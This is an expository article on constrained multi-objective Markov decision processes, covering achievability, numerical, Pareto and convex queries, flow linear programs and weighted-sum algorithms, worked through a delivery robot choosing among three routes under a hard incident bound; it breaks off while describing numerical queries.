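# Trading performance against hard safety bounds in Markov decision processes: convex queries over the achievable region

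## The problem: the best performance that hard safety bounds allow

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a controller that acts step by step, with uncertain results. Engineers use MDPs to plan robot movements, run heat pumps and check communication protocols. Much of the classical theory concerns minimising a single quantity, such as cost, but safety usually adds other objectives. For example, a delivery robot should rarely cause an incident and should also arrive on time, but safer routes are often slower. One way to resolve this conflict is to set a fixed limit on the expected number of incidents and find the best performance within it. Researchers in operations research and reinforcement learning call this problem a constrained MDP. In probabilistic model checking, the branch of computer science that verifies systems with random behaviour, it belongs to multi-objective model checking.

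*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard objectives from soft ones. A system must meet its hard objectives, such as safety. Soft objectives, such as low cost or quick completion of a task, are desirable, but a designer may trade them off when necessary. The paper's algorithm, the convex query, finds the best compromise among the soft objectives that the hard ones permit.

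### Markov decision processes and policies

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the start; a set of actions available in each state; and, for every state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

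A policy, also called a scheduler, strategy or adversary, is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy prescribes a single action at each step, while a randomised policy prescribes probabilities from which the action is drawn. A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state and not on the path that led there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that deterministic memoryless policies are the easiest to implement. Randomisation can be hard to justify, for instance to medical staff when the actions are treatments.

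Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines which run of the system occurs. A "reward" assigns a number to every action in every state, and by convention it has that name even when it measures something bad. The expected total of a reward under the policy is the sum of these numbers along a run, averaged over all possible runs. Minutes of delay, units of energy and money spent can all be expressed directly as expected totals.

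Probabilities can also be expressed as expected total rewards. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) describes how to do this for the probability of reaching some state. A run earns a reward of 1 when it first arrives there and 0 at all other times, so the average total is exactly the probability. This requires knowing whether the run has already collected the reward, so Forejt and colleagues enlarge the state to record it. Su and colleagues treat continuous measurements in a similar way. They pick a threshold for, say, the time left before a collision, and reward the event that the measured time is no longer than the threshold. The expected total is then the probability of that event, and using several thresholds approximates the whole distribution.

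The standard way to find the best expected total for a single reward is value iteration. It keeps an estimate, usually starting at zero, of the best total obtainable from each state. In each round, it computes for every action available in a state the immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average of the next states' current estimates. The best result becomes the state's new estimate. If the grid robot keeps heading east and the reward counts its attempts, the estimates of the expected number of attempts are 1, 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 and so on, approaching the true value of 5/3 but never reaching it. When later rewards are discounted by a fixed factor γ per step, Grand-Clément shows that the error shrinks by at least that factor in every round. Value iteration can then stop when another round would change no estimate by more than ε(1 − γ), because all estimates are already within ε of the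 true values. There is no rule this simple for undiscounted totals. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), standard value iteration in the popular model checkers had no sound stopping criterion until about a decade ago.

### A robot with three routes

One small example will serve for all the methods. At the start of each mission a delivery robot takes one of three routes.

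| Route | Probability of an incident | Incidents per 100 missions | Minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

As an MDP, this problem has a start state with three actions. Action A leads to an "incident" state with probability 0.04 and to safe arrival otherwise. Actions B and C work the same way, with incident probabilities of 0.01 and 0. A policy's value vector lists its expected total for each objective. The three routes have value vectors A = (4, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 4), where the first entry is incidents per 100 missions and the second is minutes of delay.

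The hard bound is at most 0.5 incidents per 100 missions. "Hard" means that no amount of time saved can make up for exceeding it. A mission can still have an incident under a policy that meets the bound, because the bound limits only the expected number of incidents.

Of the three routes, only C meets the bound, and it takes 4 minutes. But the robot may also choose its route at random. If it tosses a fair coin between B and C, the expected values are halfway between those of the two routes, at 0.5 incidents and 2.5 minutes. This policy just meets the bound and is on average 1.5 minutes faster than C.

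More generally, if the robot takes the routes with probabilities a, b and c, which add up to 1, the value vector is (4a + b, b + 4c). As the probabilities vary, these points fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. This triangle is the achievable region, the set of value vectors of all policies. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) opens with almost the same example. In its MDP, one choice among three actions gives probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) or (0.5, 0.5) of reaching two different goals, and randomising among the actions gives every point in the triangle with these corners.

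A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The triangle is convex, and so is the achievable region of every MDP whose expected totals are finite. If two policies have value vectors v and w, a controller can choose the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p at the start, then follow the chosen policy throughout. This mixed policy has the value vector pv + (1 − p)w, which covers the whole segment between v and w as p goes from 0 to 1.

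A polytope is the smallest convex set that contains a given finite list of points. A triangle, for example, is the polytope given by its three corners. When the totals are finite, the achievable region is always a polytope, which follows from the linear program for the same problem. Each of its corners is achieved by a deterministic policy. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a researcher who weighs recognition against effort. The corners of the trade-off correspond to writing no paper, posting one to an online archive, and resubmitting one to a conference until it is accepted. All the other best trade-offs are mixtures of these.

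One can also describe a polytope from outside, by half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a line. If x stands for incidents and y for delay, the triangle consists of the points that satisfy

- 3x + y ≥ 4 (the side through B and C),
- x + 3y ≥ 4 (the side through A and B),
- x + y ≤ 4 (the side through A and C).

A face of a polytope is the set of points at which some linear function is largest or smallest. Over the triangle, the function x + y is smallest only at corner B, so B is a face. The function 3x + y is smallest along the entire edge from B to C, so that edge is also a face.

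Incidents and delay are both bad, so much of the triangle is of no practical interest. For example, an even mix of A and C gives (2, 2), and route B is better on both counts. The Pareto curve is the set of achievable points for which no other achievable point is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one. Here it consists of the edges AB and BC. Etessami and colleagues, among others, also count a vector as achievable if some policy does at least as well in every objective. This wider definition extends the region beyond the triangle, for example to (3, 3), but does not change the Pareto curve.

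The hard bound cuts the triangle along the line x = 0.5 and leaves a smaller triangle with corners C, (0.5, 2.5) and (0.5, 3.5). *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, if any policies meet a finite set of such bounds, the value vectors of all those policies again form a convex polytope.

### Four queries

Forejt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of query about the achievable region, and Su and colleagues add a fourth.

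An achievability query is the question of whether a single policy can meet every bound in a list. The robot can keep to 0.5 incidents per 100 missions and 3 minutes of delay, since choosing between B and C by coin toss does so with half a minute to spare. It cannot if the delay limit is 2 minutes, because every achievable point satisfies 3x + y ≥ 4, where x is incidents per 100 missions and y is minutes of delay. The limits of 0.5 incidents and 2 minutes give only 3.5, and smaller values give less. A positive answer thus comes with a policy that meets the bounds, and a negative answer comes with a half-space that contains the whole achievable region but no point within the bounds.

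A numerical query leaves one objective open and optimises it within bounds on the others. For the robot, this means the least delay with at most 0.5 incidents. The inequality 3x + y ≥ 4 gives a delay of at least 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 minutes, and the coin toss reaches this figure, so the answer is 2.5. The manual page PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* sets out how to put such questions to PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. With reward structures named "delay" and "incidents", the robot's query would read

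`multi(R{"delay"}min=? [ C ], R{"incidents"}<=0.5 [ C ])`

where the letter C stands for a cumulative total and has nothing to do with the route.

A Pareto query fixes no bounds and returns the whole Pareto curve. For the robot, this is the bent line from A through B to C. Preventing one more incident per 100 missions adds a third of a minute to each mission between A and B, and three minutes between B and C. A designer who has not yet settled on a bound can use the curve to compare such trade-offs. In larger models, the curve can be very complicated. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and only two objectives whose Pareto curves have at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Tools therefore compute approximations, and Su and colleagues set Pareto queries aside because they consider them practical only for a very small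 number of objectives.

The convex query keeps the hard bounds and replaces the single open objective with a loss, a function of the whole value vector that measures how bad a trade-off is. Formally, let R be the achievable region, let l and u be vectors of lower and upper bounds, some of them possibly infinite, and let ℓ be the loss. The task is to

minimise ℓ(x) over all x in R with l ≤ x ≤ u.

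The loss must be convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. A point that is best among its neighbours within the bounds is therefore best overall. Su and colleagues also require the loss to have a continuous gradient, which rules out kinks.

If the loss is the delay, the convex query is the same as the numerical query, and its answer is again (0.5, 2.5). Su and colleagues' example of a loss is the squared distance from a soft target, a point that the designer would like to reach but may miss. If the robot's target is no incidents and 3 minutes, no policy attains it. The nearest achievable point is (0.3, 3.1), which the robot reaches by taking B in 30 per cent of missions and C in 70 per cent. This point is well within the hard bound, so the bound does not affect the answer. If the target is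 no incidents and 2 minutes, the nearest achievable point is (0.6, 2.2), which breaks the bound, and the best permitted point is again (0.5, 2.5). A numerical query cannot express a preference for points near a target, because it optimises one objective and treats the others as limits.

### Why one weighted sum is not enough

A common shortcut is to optimise a weighted sum of the objectives. A weighted sum of expected totals is itself the expected total of a single reward, the weighted sum of the individual rewards, so the task becomes an ordinary MDP that value iteration can handle. If the robot's incidents have weight w and its delay has weight 1 − w, the sums to minimise are 4w for route A, 1 for route B and 4(1 − w) for route C.

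Route A is best for w below 1/4, route B for w between 1/4 and 3/4, and route C for w above 3/4. An even mix of B and C solves the robot's problem, but it is optimal only at w = 3/4, where B, C and all mixtures of the two tie with a sum of 1. At that weighting, a solver may return B, which breaks the bound, or C, which takes a minute and a half longer than necessary.

Choosing the weights more finely can't fix this, because an MDP with one objective always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Grand-Clément proves this for discounted totals. In each state, the expected result is linear in the controller's action probabilities, so putting all the probability on one of the best actions maximizes it. The optimal value vectors for a given weighting form a face of the region, and every face has a corner. But the hard bound can cut an edge at any point between its corners, and the best performance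 the bound allows is at that point.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) traces the error to a tempting use of Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalties for breaking a bound. For the robot, the correct multiplier is 3 minutes per incident, the slope of the edge BC. The task then becomes minimising y + 3(x − 0.5) without any bound. Route B gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and route C gives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The multiplier therefore gives the right optimal delay, but it doesn't determine which policy attains it, since B and C tie and neither solves the original bounded problem.

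*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the weights are even less informative. An agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that the agent maximises a weighted sum of the time spent in each place, with a weight of 1 on the base. If both sites have weights below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves less than the two thirds that the sites need. If one site has a weight above 1 and above that of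 the other, the agent stays there permanently. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal, so solving the weighted problem doesn't help to find the right one.

One could insist on deterministic policies and accept the loss of performance. For the robot, this would mean route C and 4 minutes. In general, according to the same blog post, the loss can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst. The restriction also makes the computation harder. The post shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the bounds is NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start.

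Convex losses have the same problem even when no hard bound is active. The point (0.3, 3.1), closest to the target of no incidents and 3 minutes, also lies between B and C on the edge BC, and the only weights that make it optimal make the whole edge optimal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states more generally that goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and action cannot, in general, be expressed by a fixed reward. Weighted sums are still useful because each one takes little compute to optimise and yields a point on the boundary of the region. An algorithm that uses them has to change the weights from round to round and mix the resulting policies.

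## Deciding by linear programming over expected visits

Even a small MDP has infinitely many policies, because a policy may randomise and may depend on the whole history of a run, so no algorithm can check them one at a time. Etessami and colleagues instead solve for expected visit counts, the average number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. These counts satisfy linear equations, and every objective is a linear function of them. An achievability query therefore becomes a linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities in finitely many variables, often with a linear function to minimise or maximise.

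### The flow equations

In the basic version of the method, each objective is the probability of reaching a target, which is a set of states. Different targets may share states. All target states are absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there. Let α(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s.

For every state s outside the targets and every action a, let y(s,a) be the expected number of times that the run takes a in s. Departures from s must balance arrivals, provided that starting in s counts as an arrival and that a step which stays in place counts as both. On average, therefore,

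Σ_a y(s,a) − Σ_{t,b} p(t,b,s) · y(t,b) = α(s),

where p(t,b,s) is the probability that action b in state t leads to s. The sum over a counts the departures from s, and the sum over t and b counts the arrivals by a step of the run. Liquid in a network of pipes obeys the same kind of law, hence the name "flow" for a solution. For the grid robot that keeps heading east and succeeds with probability 0.6, the equation is y − 0.4y = 1. Its solution is 5/3, the exact number of attempts that value iteration only approached.

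A target state f needs just one number, the expected number of arrivals from outside the targets:

y(f) = Σ_{t,b} p(t,b,f) · y(t,b).

A run can make such an arrival only once, so this average is a probability. The probability of reaching a target is the sum of y(f) over the states f in it. A solver can check whether some policy reaches each target i with probability at least r_i, given the equations above, the condition that no y is negative, and, for each target i, the inequality that this sum is at least r_i.

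The same program can also handle expected total rewards. If action a in state s earns a reward ρ(s,a), the expected total is Σ ρ(s,a) · y(s,a), which is also linear in the counts. According to Forejt and colleagues, later work added these totals to the method and implemented it.

Safety limits are usually upper bounds, whereas the inequalities for the targets are lower bounds. Etessami and colleagues convert an upper bound into a lower bound by taking the opposite event. Every mission ends in either an incident or safe arrival, so limiting the probability of an incident to at most 0.005 is equivalent to making safe arrival a target with probability at least 0.995. For a strict bound, such as a probability above 0.9, they add a variable z, require a probability of at least 0.9 + z and maximise z. Some policy meets the strict bound if and only if the maximum is positive.

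### The robot's linear program

The robot with three routes makes a single choice, so its program has three unknown counts and one flow equation. With incidents per 100 missions and delay in minutes, the task is to

minimise y(B) + 4y(C)

subject to

- y(A) + y(B) + y(C) = 1,
- 4y(A) + y(B) ≤ 0.5,
- y(A), y(B), y(C) ≥ 0.

This program can be solved by hand. Replacing y(C) by 1 − y(A) − y(B) turns the delay into 4 − 4y(A) − 3y(B), so for any given y(A), y(B) should be as large as possible. The safety bound limits y(B) to at most 0.5 − 4y(A), which gives a delay of 2.5 + 8y(A). This is smallest when y(A) = 0, so the best choice is y(B) = y(C) = 0.5, the fair coin toss between B and C.

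Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solution proves that no better answer to the first exists. For the robot, solving the dual gives the penalty per incident that yields the highest lower bound on the delay. This penalty is the Lagrange multiplier of 3 minutes, and it gives the same bound of 2.5 minutes as the inequality 3x + y ≥ 4.

The multiplier alone left B and C tied. Linear programming solvers normally return both the primal and dual solutions, so the designer gets the right mixture and a proof that it is optimal.

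### From policies to flows and back

It isn't obvious that the program covers every policy, or that every solution belongs to one. Theorem 3.2 of Etessami and colleagues settles both points. For positive bounds r_1, …, r_k, and after a clean-up of the MDP, the following conditions are equivalent:

- some memoryless policy, possibly a randomised one, reaches each target i with probability at least r_i;
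- the flow equations have a non-negative solution that meets the same bounds;
- some policy of any kind reaches each target i with probability at least r_i.

Visit counts can be infinite, for example if a policy cycles forever among states outside the targets, so a graph search first removes every state with no path to a target. Any probability of moving into a removed state counts as lost.

A policy could still circle among the remaining states, so Etessami and colleagues also adjust the policy. If it arrives at a point from which it would never reach a target, they switch it to a memoryless policy that reaches some target with positive probability. The switch cannot make any target less likely, because the chance was already zero. It could make an incident more likely, which is one reason to restate upper bounds as lower ones first. After these two steps, the policy has some chance of reaching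 a target from every remaining state. The probability that the run is still outside the targets therefore shrinks geometrically, and the expected visit counts are finite.

Now take a memoryless policy of this kind, and let P be the matrix of its one-step probabilities between the states outside the targets. After n steps, the probabilities of being in each of these states are αPⁿ. The expected numbers of visits are therefore

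α(I + P + P² + …) = α(I − P)⁻¹.

Multiplying each state's visits by the policy's action probabilities gives the counts y(s,a). These counts satisfy the flow equations and yield the same target probabilities as the policy.

In the opposite direction, one reads a policy off a flow by dividing each count by its state's total:

probability of a in s = y(s,a) / Σ_b y(s,b).

If a state's total is zero, the policy never visits that state and may choose any action there. We still have to check that the policy produces the counts it was built from. With the action probabilities fixed, only the states' totals, z, are unknown, and the flow equations reduce to z = α + zP. This system has exactly one solution for the states from which flow reaches a target. The original totals and the policy's actual expected visits both solve it, so they are equal.

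A solution may also contain flow that circulates in a closed loop that no run enters. The equations permit this because as much flow leaves the loop as enters it. Such flow never reaches a target, so the theorem still holds. But if the loop earns rewards, the solver could count totals for the policy that no run collects. Forejt and colleagues assume that rewards with a lower bound and no time limit cannot grow without limit under the policies in question.

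In the robot's program the counts were already probabilities, because each mission passed through the start once. A small change shows why the division matters. Suppose that route B is closed on one attempt in five, and that the robot then returns to the start and chooses again. The flow equation becomes

y(A) + y(B) + y(C) − 0.2y(B) = 1.

The counts y(A) = 0, y(B) = 0.5 and y(C) = 0.6 satisfy it. They add up to 1.1 visits to the start, so the policy must choose B with probability 0.5/1.1 = 5/11 and C with probability 6/11 on each visit.

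A mixed policy has the same counts. Before setting out, the robot draws B with probability 0.4 or C with probability 0.6, and it sticks to the draw. If it draws B, it needs 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average. It therefore attempts B 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 times per mission on average, and takes C 0.6 times. Equal counts mean equal expected totals for every reward, so the division turns a mixed policy, under which the robot must remember its draw, into a memoryless one with the same value vector.

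### Policies with unlimited memory

It remains to show that a policy which uses the whole history cannot do better than a memoryless one, which Etessami and colleagues do by contradiction. Suppose some policy achieves bounds r that no memoryless policy can. The set of bounds that memoryless policies achieve is convex, because it is the image of the flows under a linear map. A hyperplane must then separate r from this set, so there are non-negative weights w for which w·r is larger than w·x for every x in the set.

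Next, we give the MDP a single reward, received when a run enters the targets and equal to the sum of the weights of all targets that contain the state it enters. The expected reward of any policy is the weighted sum of its target probabilities. By classical theory, a deterministic memoryless policy maximises this expected reward over all policies, including those with memory. So no policy can have a larger weighted sum than the best memoryless one, and r cannot exist.

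Discounting makes the detour unnecessary. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives*, had already studied several discounted rewards at once. They showed that memoryless policies achieve every point on the Pareto curve, though these policies may have to randomise. With a discount factor γ, a visit after n steps counts as γⁿ of a visit, and the flow equation becomes

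Σ_a y(s,a) − γ Σ_{t,b} p(t,b,s) · y(t,b) = α(s).

Adding up these equations over all states shows that the counts total 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, or 100 for γ = 0.99. The counts are therefore always finite, so the MDP needs no preprocessing. For any policy, even one with memory, dividing the discounted count of each state-action pair by the total for its state gives a memoryless policy with the same value vector.

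### Why the achievable region is a polytope

The flow equations and the conditions y ≥ 0 describe a polyhedron, a set with finitely many flat sides. Each value vector is a linear function of the flow, so the achievable region is the image of this polyhedron under a linear map. The image may have fewer dimensions, but it is still a polyhedron. If all expected totals are finite, the region is also bounded, which makes it a polytope.

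Each corner of the achievable region is the value vector of a deterministic memoryless policy. For each corner, some weighted sum of the objectives is optimal only at that corner. Some deterministic memoryless policy optimises this sum, so its value vector must be that corner.

Counting constraints shows that the best policy within k hard bounds needs to randomise in at most k states. If a linear program in non-negative variables has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints other than non-negativity. Without hard bounds, a flow program has one equation for each state that the flow visits, and each of these states needs at least one action with a positive count. Each visited state therefore has exactly one such action at the corner, and the policy is deterministic. Each hard bound adds one constraint,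 which allows at most one more positive count and so at most one more state in which the policy randomises. The robot, for example, has one bound and tosses a coin in one state.

These questions are easy to decide because the flows form a convex set. Requiring a single action per state would remove the convexity and make the decision NP-complete.

### Goals that need memory

Some goals concern the whole infinite run rather than reaching a target once, such as a robot returning to its charging point again and again. Memoryless policies may not be enough for these goals.

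Etessami and colleagues give a small example with two states, P1 and P2. At P1 the controller can choose action a, which leads back to P1, or action b, which leads to P2, where the run then stays. The controller wants to visit each state infinitely often with positive probability. A memoryless policy that chooses b with any positive probability will eventually leave P1 for good. A deterministic policy with memory either chooses b at some point or never does, so it can meet only one of the two goals. The controller can meet both by tossing a coin between a and b on the first arrival at P1 and, if the coin selects a, choosing a ever after. Each goal then has probability 1/2. This policy must use both randomisation and memory of the coin toss.

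Etessami and colleagues handle such goals in general by turning them back into targets. They first enlarge the states to record the run's progress towards each goal. For every subset of the goals, they then find the states from which some policy fulfils every goal in the subset with probability 1. In these states they add an action, "commit to this subset", that leads to a new absorbing state. The probability of fulfilling a goal equals the probability of reaching an absorbing state whose subset includes it. In the example, the flow program assigns a count of 1/2 to committing to P1 and 1/2 to committing to P2. A memoryless policy for the enlarged MDP thus acts as a policy with memory in the original.

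The number of subsets doubles with each additional goal, so the method is efficient for large MDPs only when there are few goals. This suits typical applications, where the model is far larger than the query. If a query only requires some goals to have probability 1 and others to have positive probability, a graph search can decide it without linear programming.

### A convex query as a single program

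The flow program needs only a small change to answer convex queries. Let ρ_i be the reward for objective i, and keep the loss ℓ and the bounds l and u. The task is to

minimise ℓ(x)

subject to

- x_i = Σ ρ_i(s,a) · y(s,a) for every objective i,
- the flow equations, with y ≥ 0,
- l ≤ x ≤ u.

The constraints are linear, as before. The loss is convex in x, and x is linear in y, so the loss is also convex in y. The whole query is therefore a single convex program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

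For the robot with the soft target of no incidents and 3 minutes, the loss is

(4y(A) + y(B))² + (y(B) + 4y(C) − 3)².

Its minimum is at the mixture already found, y(A) = 0, y(B) = 0.3 and y(C) = 0.7, with a loss of 0.1. At this point, the loss grows at a rate of 2.4 with y(A) and 0.8 with each of y(B) and y(C). Shifting a little probability between B and C therefore doesn't change the loss to first order, and shifting some to A increases it. Because the problem is convex, it follows that no other mixture has a lower loss.

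The single program can also handle losses with kinks, which Su and colleagues exclude. Suppose the designer cares only about the larger of two misses, incidents above zero and minutes above 3. The designer adds a variable z, requires 4y(A) + y(B) ≤ z and y(B) + 4y(C) − 3 ≤ z, and minimises z, which is an ordinary linear program. The minimum is z = 0.25, which the robot attains by taking B in a quarter of its missions and C in the rest.

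In general, one can solve a convex program only to a given accuracy, because the exact answer may be irrational. If the loss is 12x⁴ + y, for x incidents and y minutes, the best achievable point has x equal to the cube root of 1/16, about 0.397. The ellipsoid method, for example, keeps an ellipsoid that contains an optimal point and uses the gradient of the loss to discard half of it in each round. If the loss and its gradient are easy to compute, the method takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of correct digits required.

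So the convex query could already be solved in polynomial time by combining the 2008 flow equations with general convex optimisation. The value of a dedicated algorithm like Su and colleagues' therefore depends on the size of the models it can handle in practice.

### Large models and time limits

The flow program has one variable for each state-action pair and one equation for each state, so it is about as large as the MDP. Linear programming takes polynomial time, so Etessami and colleagues conclude that one can answer an achievability query, and construct a suitable policy, in time polynomial in the size of the model. They also show how to compute an approximate Pareto curve in time polynomial in the model's size and 1/ε. For every achievable vector, the approximate curve contains a vector that is at least as good once all of the latter's entries are multiplied by 1 + ε. The developers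 of PRISM later implemented these techniques.

But polynomial time may still be too long. Verification models often describe several components running in parallel, and each one multiplies the number of states. A model with a million states and three actions in each gives a program with three million variables and a million equations, which the solver must treat as one system. Value iteration only stores an estimate for each state and sweeps through the transitions. According to Forejt and colleagues, most probabilistic verification tools use such iterative methods because they scale to much larger systems. These methods also work with compressed representations that exploit regularities in the model's structure.

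Time limits are an even greater obstacle. Suppose the hard bound concerns incidents within the first 1,000 steps. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain, so the state must include a counter. The flow program needs a separate copy of every variable for each step, so three million variables become three billion. Value iteration handles the same limit on the original model by running for 1,000 rounds, since each round looks one step further ahead.

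### Strongly polynomial time

The polynomial bound also had a theoretical weakness, because it depended on how many digits the coefficients had. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers have known since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method that linear programming takes weakly polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and bits needed to write down the data. With longer coefficients, each arithmetic operation takes longer, and the ellipsoid method also performs more operations. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm was one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

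On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists the algorithm among the major advances on linear programming. An achievability query about reachability probabilities or finite expected totals is a linear program over flows, so the number of arithmetic operations needed to decide whether any policy meets the hard bounds is now at most a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and bounds. This limit no longer depends on how precisely the designer states the probabilities, so it would stay the same if new measurements changed route B's incident probability from 0.01 to 0.010037.

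Numerical queries and convex queries with piecewise linear loss benefit in the same way. A curved loss such as 12x⁴ + y doesn't give a linear program, so the running time still depends on the accuracy required. The new algorithm also doesn't make the flow program smaller. A time limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write, but the program still needs a billion copies of the model.

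## Searching the region with weighted sums

Optimising one weighted sum can miss the policy that a hard bound requires, but a well-chosen sequence of weighted sums is enough to determine whether any policy meets the bounds. Forejt and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in 2012. Each round optimises one weighted sum, which yields a point of the achievable region and a half-space that contains the whole region. The algorithm stops when the points prove that some policy meets the bounds, or a half-space proves that none does. It only has to solve ordinary single-objective problems on the MDP, so it can use value iteration instead of the flow program, which is too large for many models.

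### The achievability algorithm

The algorithm maximises every objective, so we negate the costs. The robot's value vectors become A = (−4, 0), B = (−1, −1) and C = (0, −4). With limits of 0.5 incidents per 100 missions and 3 minutes, each entry of the value vector must be at least the matching entry of r = (−0.5, −3). We write w·x for the sum of the entries of x, weighted by the entries of w. The algorithm runs as follows.

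1. Start with an empty list X of value vectors.
2. Choose weights w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that w·r > w·x for every x in X.
3. Find a policy that maximises the weighted sum, and compute its value vector q.
4. If w·q < w·r, answer no.
5. Add q to X. If some mixture of the vectors in X is at least r in every entry, answer yes. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suitable weights for step 2 always exist, because a hyperplane separates r from the convex set of all points no better than some mixture of the vectors in X. None of the hyperplane's weights can be negative, because the set contains points that are arbitrarily bad in any one entry, and a negative weight would make the weighted sums of those points arbitrarily large.

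The answer "no" in step 4 is correct because w·q is the largest weighted sum that any policy attains. A policy that met the requirement would have a value vector of at least r in every entry, so its weighted sum would be at least w·r.

The table shows what happens for the robot if the first weights are equal. The last two columns give w·r for delay limits of 3 minutes and 2 minutes, with the incident limit at 0.5 in both.

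| Round | Weights (incidents, delay) | Best route | w·q | w·r, 3 minutes | w·r, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | B | −1 | −1.75 | −1.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | C | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (3/4, 1/4) | B or C | −1 | not needed | −0.875 |

With the limit at 3 minutes, route B exceeds the required weighted sum in round 1, so the answer can't be "no" yet, but B alone has too many incidents for a "yes". Round 2 weights only incidents and finds C. The answer is then "yes", because a mixture of B and C meets both limits if the robot takes B in between a third and half of its missions.

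With the limit at 2 minutes, the first two rounds are the same, but no mixture of B and C meets the limits. In round 3, the weighted sum is at most −1, while the limits require at least −0.875, so the answer is no. In the original units, this means the achievable region lies in the half-space 3x + y ≥ 4. The ratio of the weights, 3, is the Lagrange multiplier.

### The weighted-sum step

Step 3, the weighted-sum step, takes most of the running time. The algorithm multiplies each action's rewards by the weights, adds them up and runs value iteration on the sum. Taking the best action in each state gives a deterministic policy.

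At this point the algorithm has computed only the policy's weighted sum, not its value for each objective. For weights (1/2, 1/2), a sum of −1 could come from the value vector (−1, −1) or from (0, −2). The algorithm therefore runs a second iteration that follows the chosen policy, with no maximisation, and computes the expected total of each objective separately.

If some objectives have time limits, Forejt and colleagues add a computation that runs backwards from the latest limit to the first step. At each step, it counts only the rewards whose limits have not yet passed and records the best action. In one of their examples, a total reward without a time limit has weight 0.7, and the probability of reaching a certain state within three steps has weight 0.3. Value iteration on the reward without a time limit gives 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. Three backward steps then add 0.3 × 0.1 and bring the sum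 to 1.36, with the value vector (0.1, 1.9). The backward steps can overwrite their estimates, but the policy needs a separate table of actions for each step, so only the policy grows with the time limit.

Storing estimates for every objective in every state takes a lot of memory. The algorithm can use less by computing the objectives one after another. It can also leave out one objective with a positive weight and recover its total by subtracting the others from the weighted sum. With two objectives, this leaves only one to evaluate.

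The method also requires the rewards without time limits to be either all non-negative or all non-positive once costs are negated, because value iteration is unsound for totals without time limits that mix the two signs. The robot satisfies this condition because both of its objectives are costs. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, later work removed the restriction for MDPs in which no policy can keep a run cycling forever.

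### Choosing the next weights

Many weightings usually satisfy the condition in step 2, and the choice affects the number of rounds. Forejt and colleagues begin with each objective on its own, giving it weight 1 and the others 0. After that they choose the weights by a small linear program:

maximise d subject to w·r − w·x ≥ d for every x in X,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The program has one variable per objective, plus d, and one inequality per point found, so its size does not depend on the number of states.

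For the robot with limits of 0.5 incidents and 2 minutes, once B and C are known, the two inequalities are

- 0.5w₁ − w₂ ≥ d for B,
- −0.5w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ d for C.

The largest possible d is 0.125, at w = (3/4, 1/4), the weights of round 3. Because the weights add up to 1, d is the amount that must be subtracted from every entry of r before some mixture of the known points meets them all, not a Euclidean distance as Forejt and colleagues describe it. Raising both of the robot's limits by 0.125, to 0.625 incidents and 2.125 minutes, would be just enough to make the query achievable.

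Starting with single objectives can take longer. For the robot, it adds one round to each query, because the algorithm also computes the value vector of route A, which isn't necessary for either answer. But it shows early on how good each objective can be, and it reveals any limit that is impossible to meet on its own.

### Finding the best value of one objective

A numerical query, such as finding the robot's least delay with at most 0.5 incidents, needs only a small change. Forejt and colleagues also set a bound on the objective being optimized, and tighten it as they find better policies. This bound starts at the worst value that any policy yields, which a separate run of value iteration can compute. For the robot, that value is 4 minutes, so initially r = (−0.5, −4).

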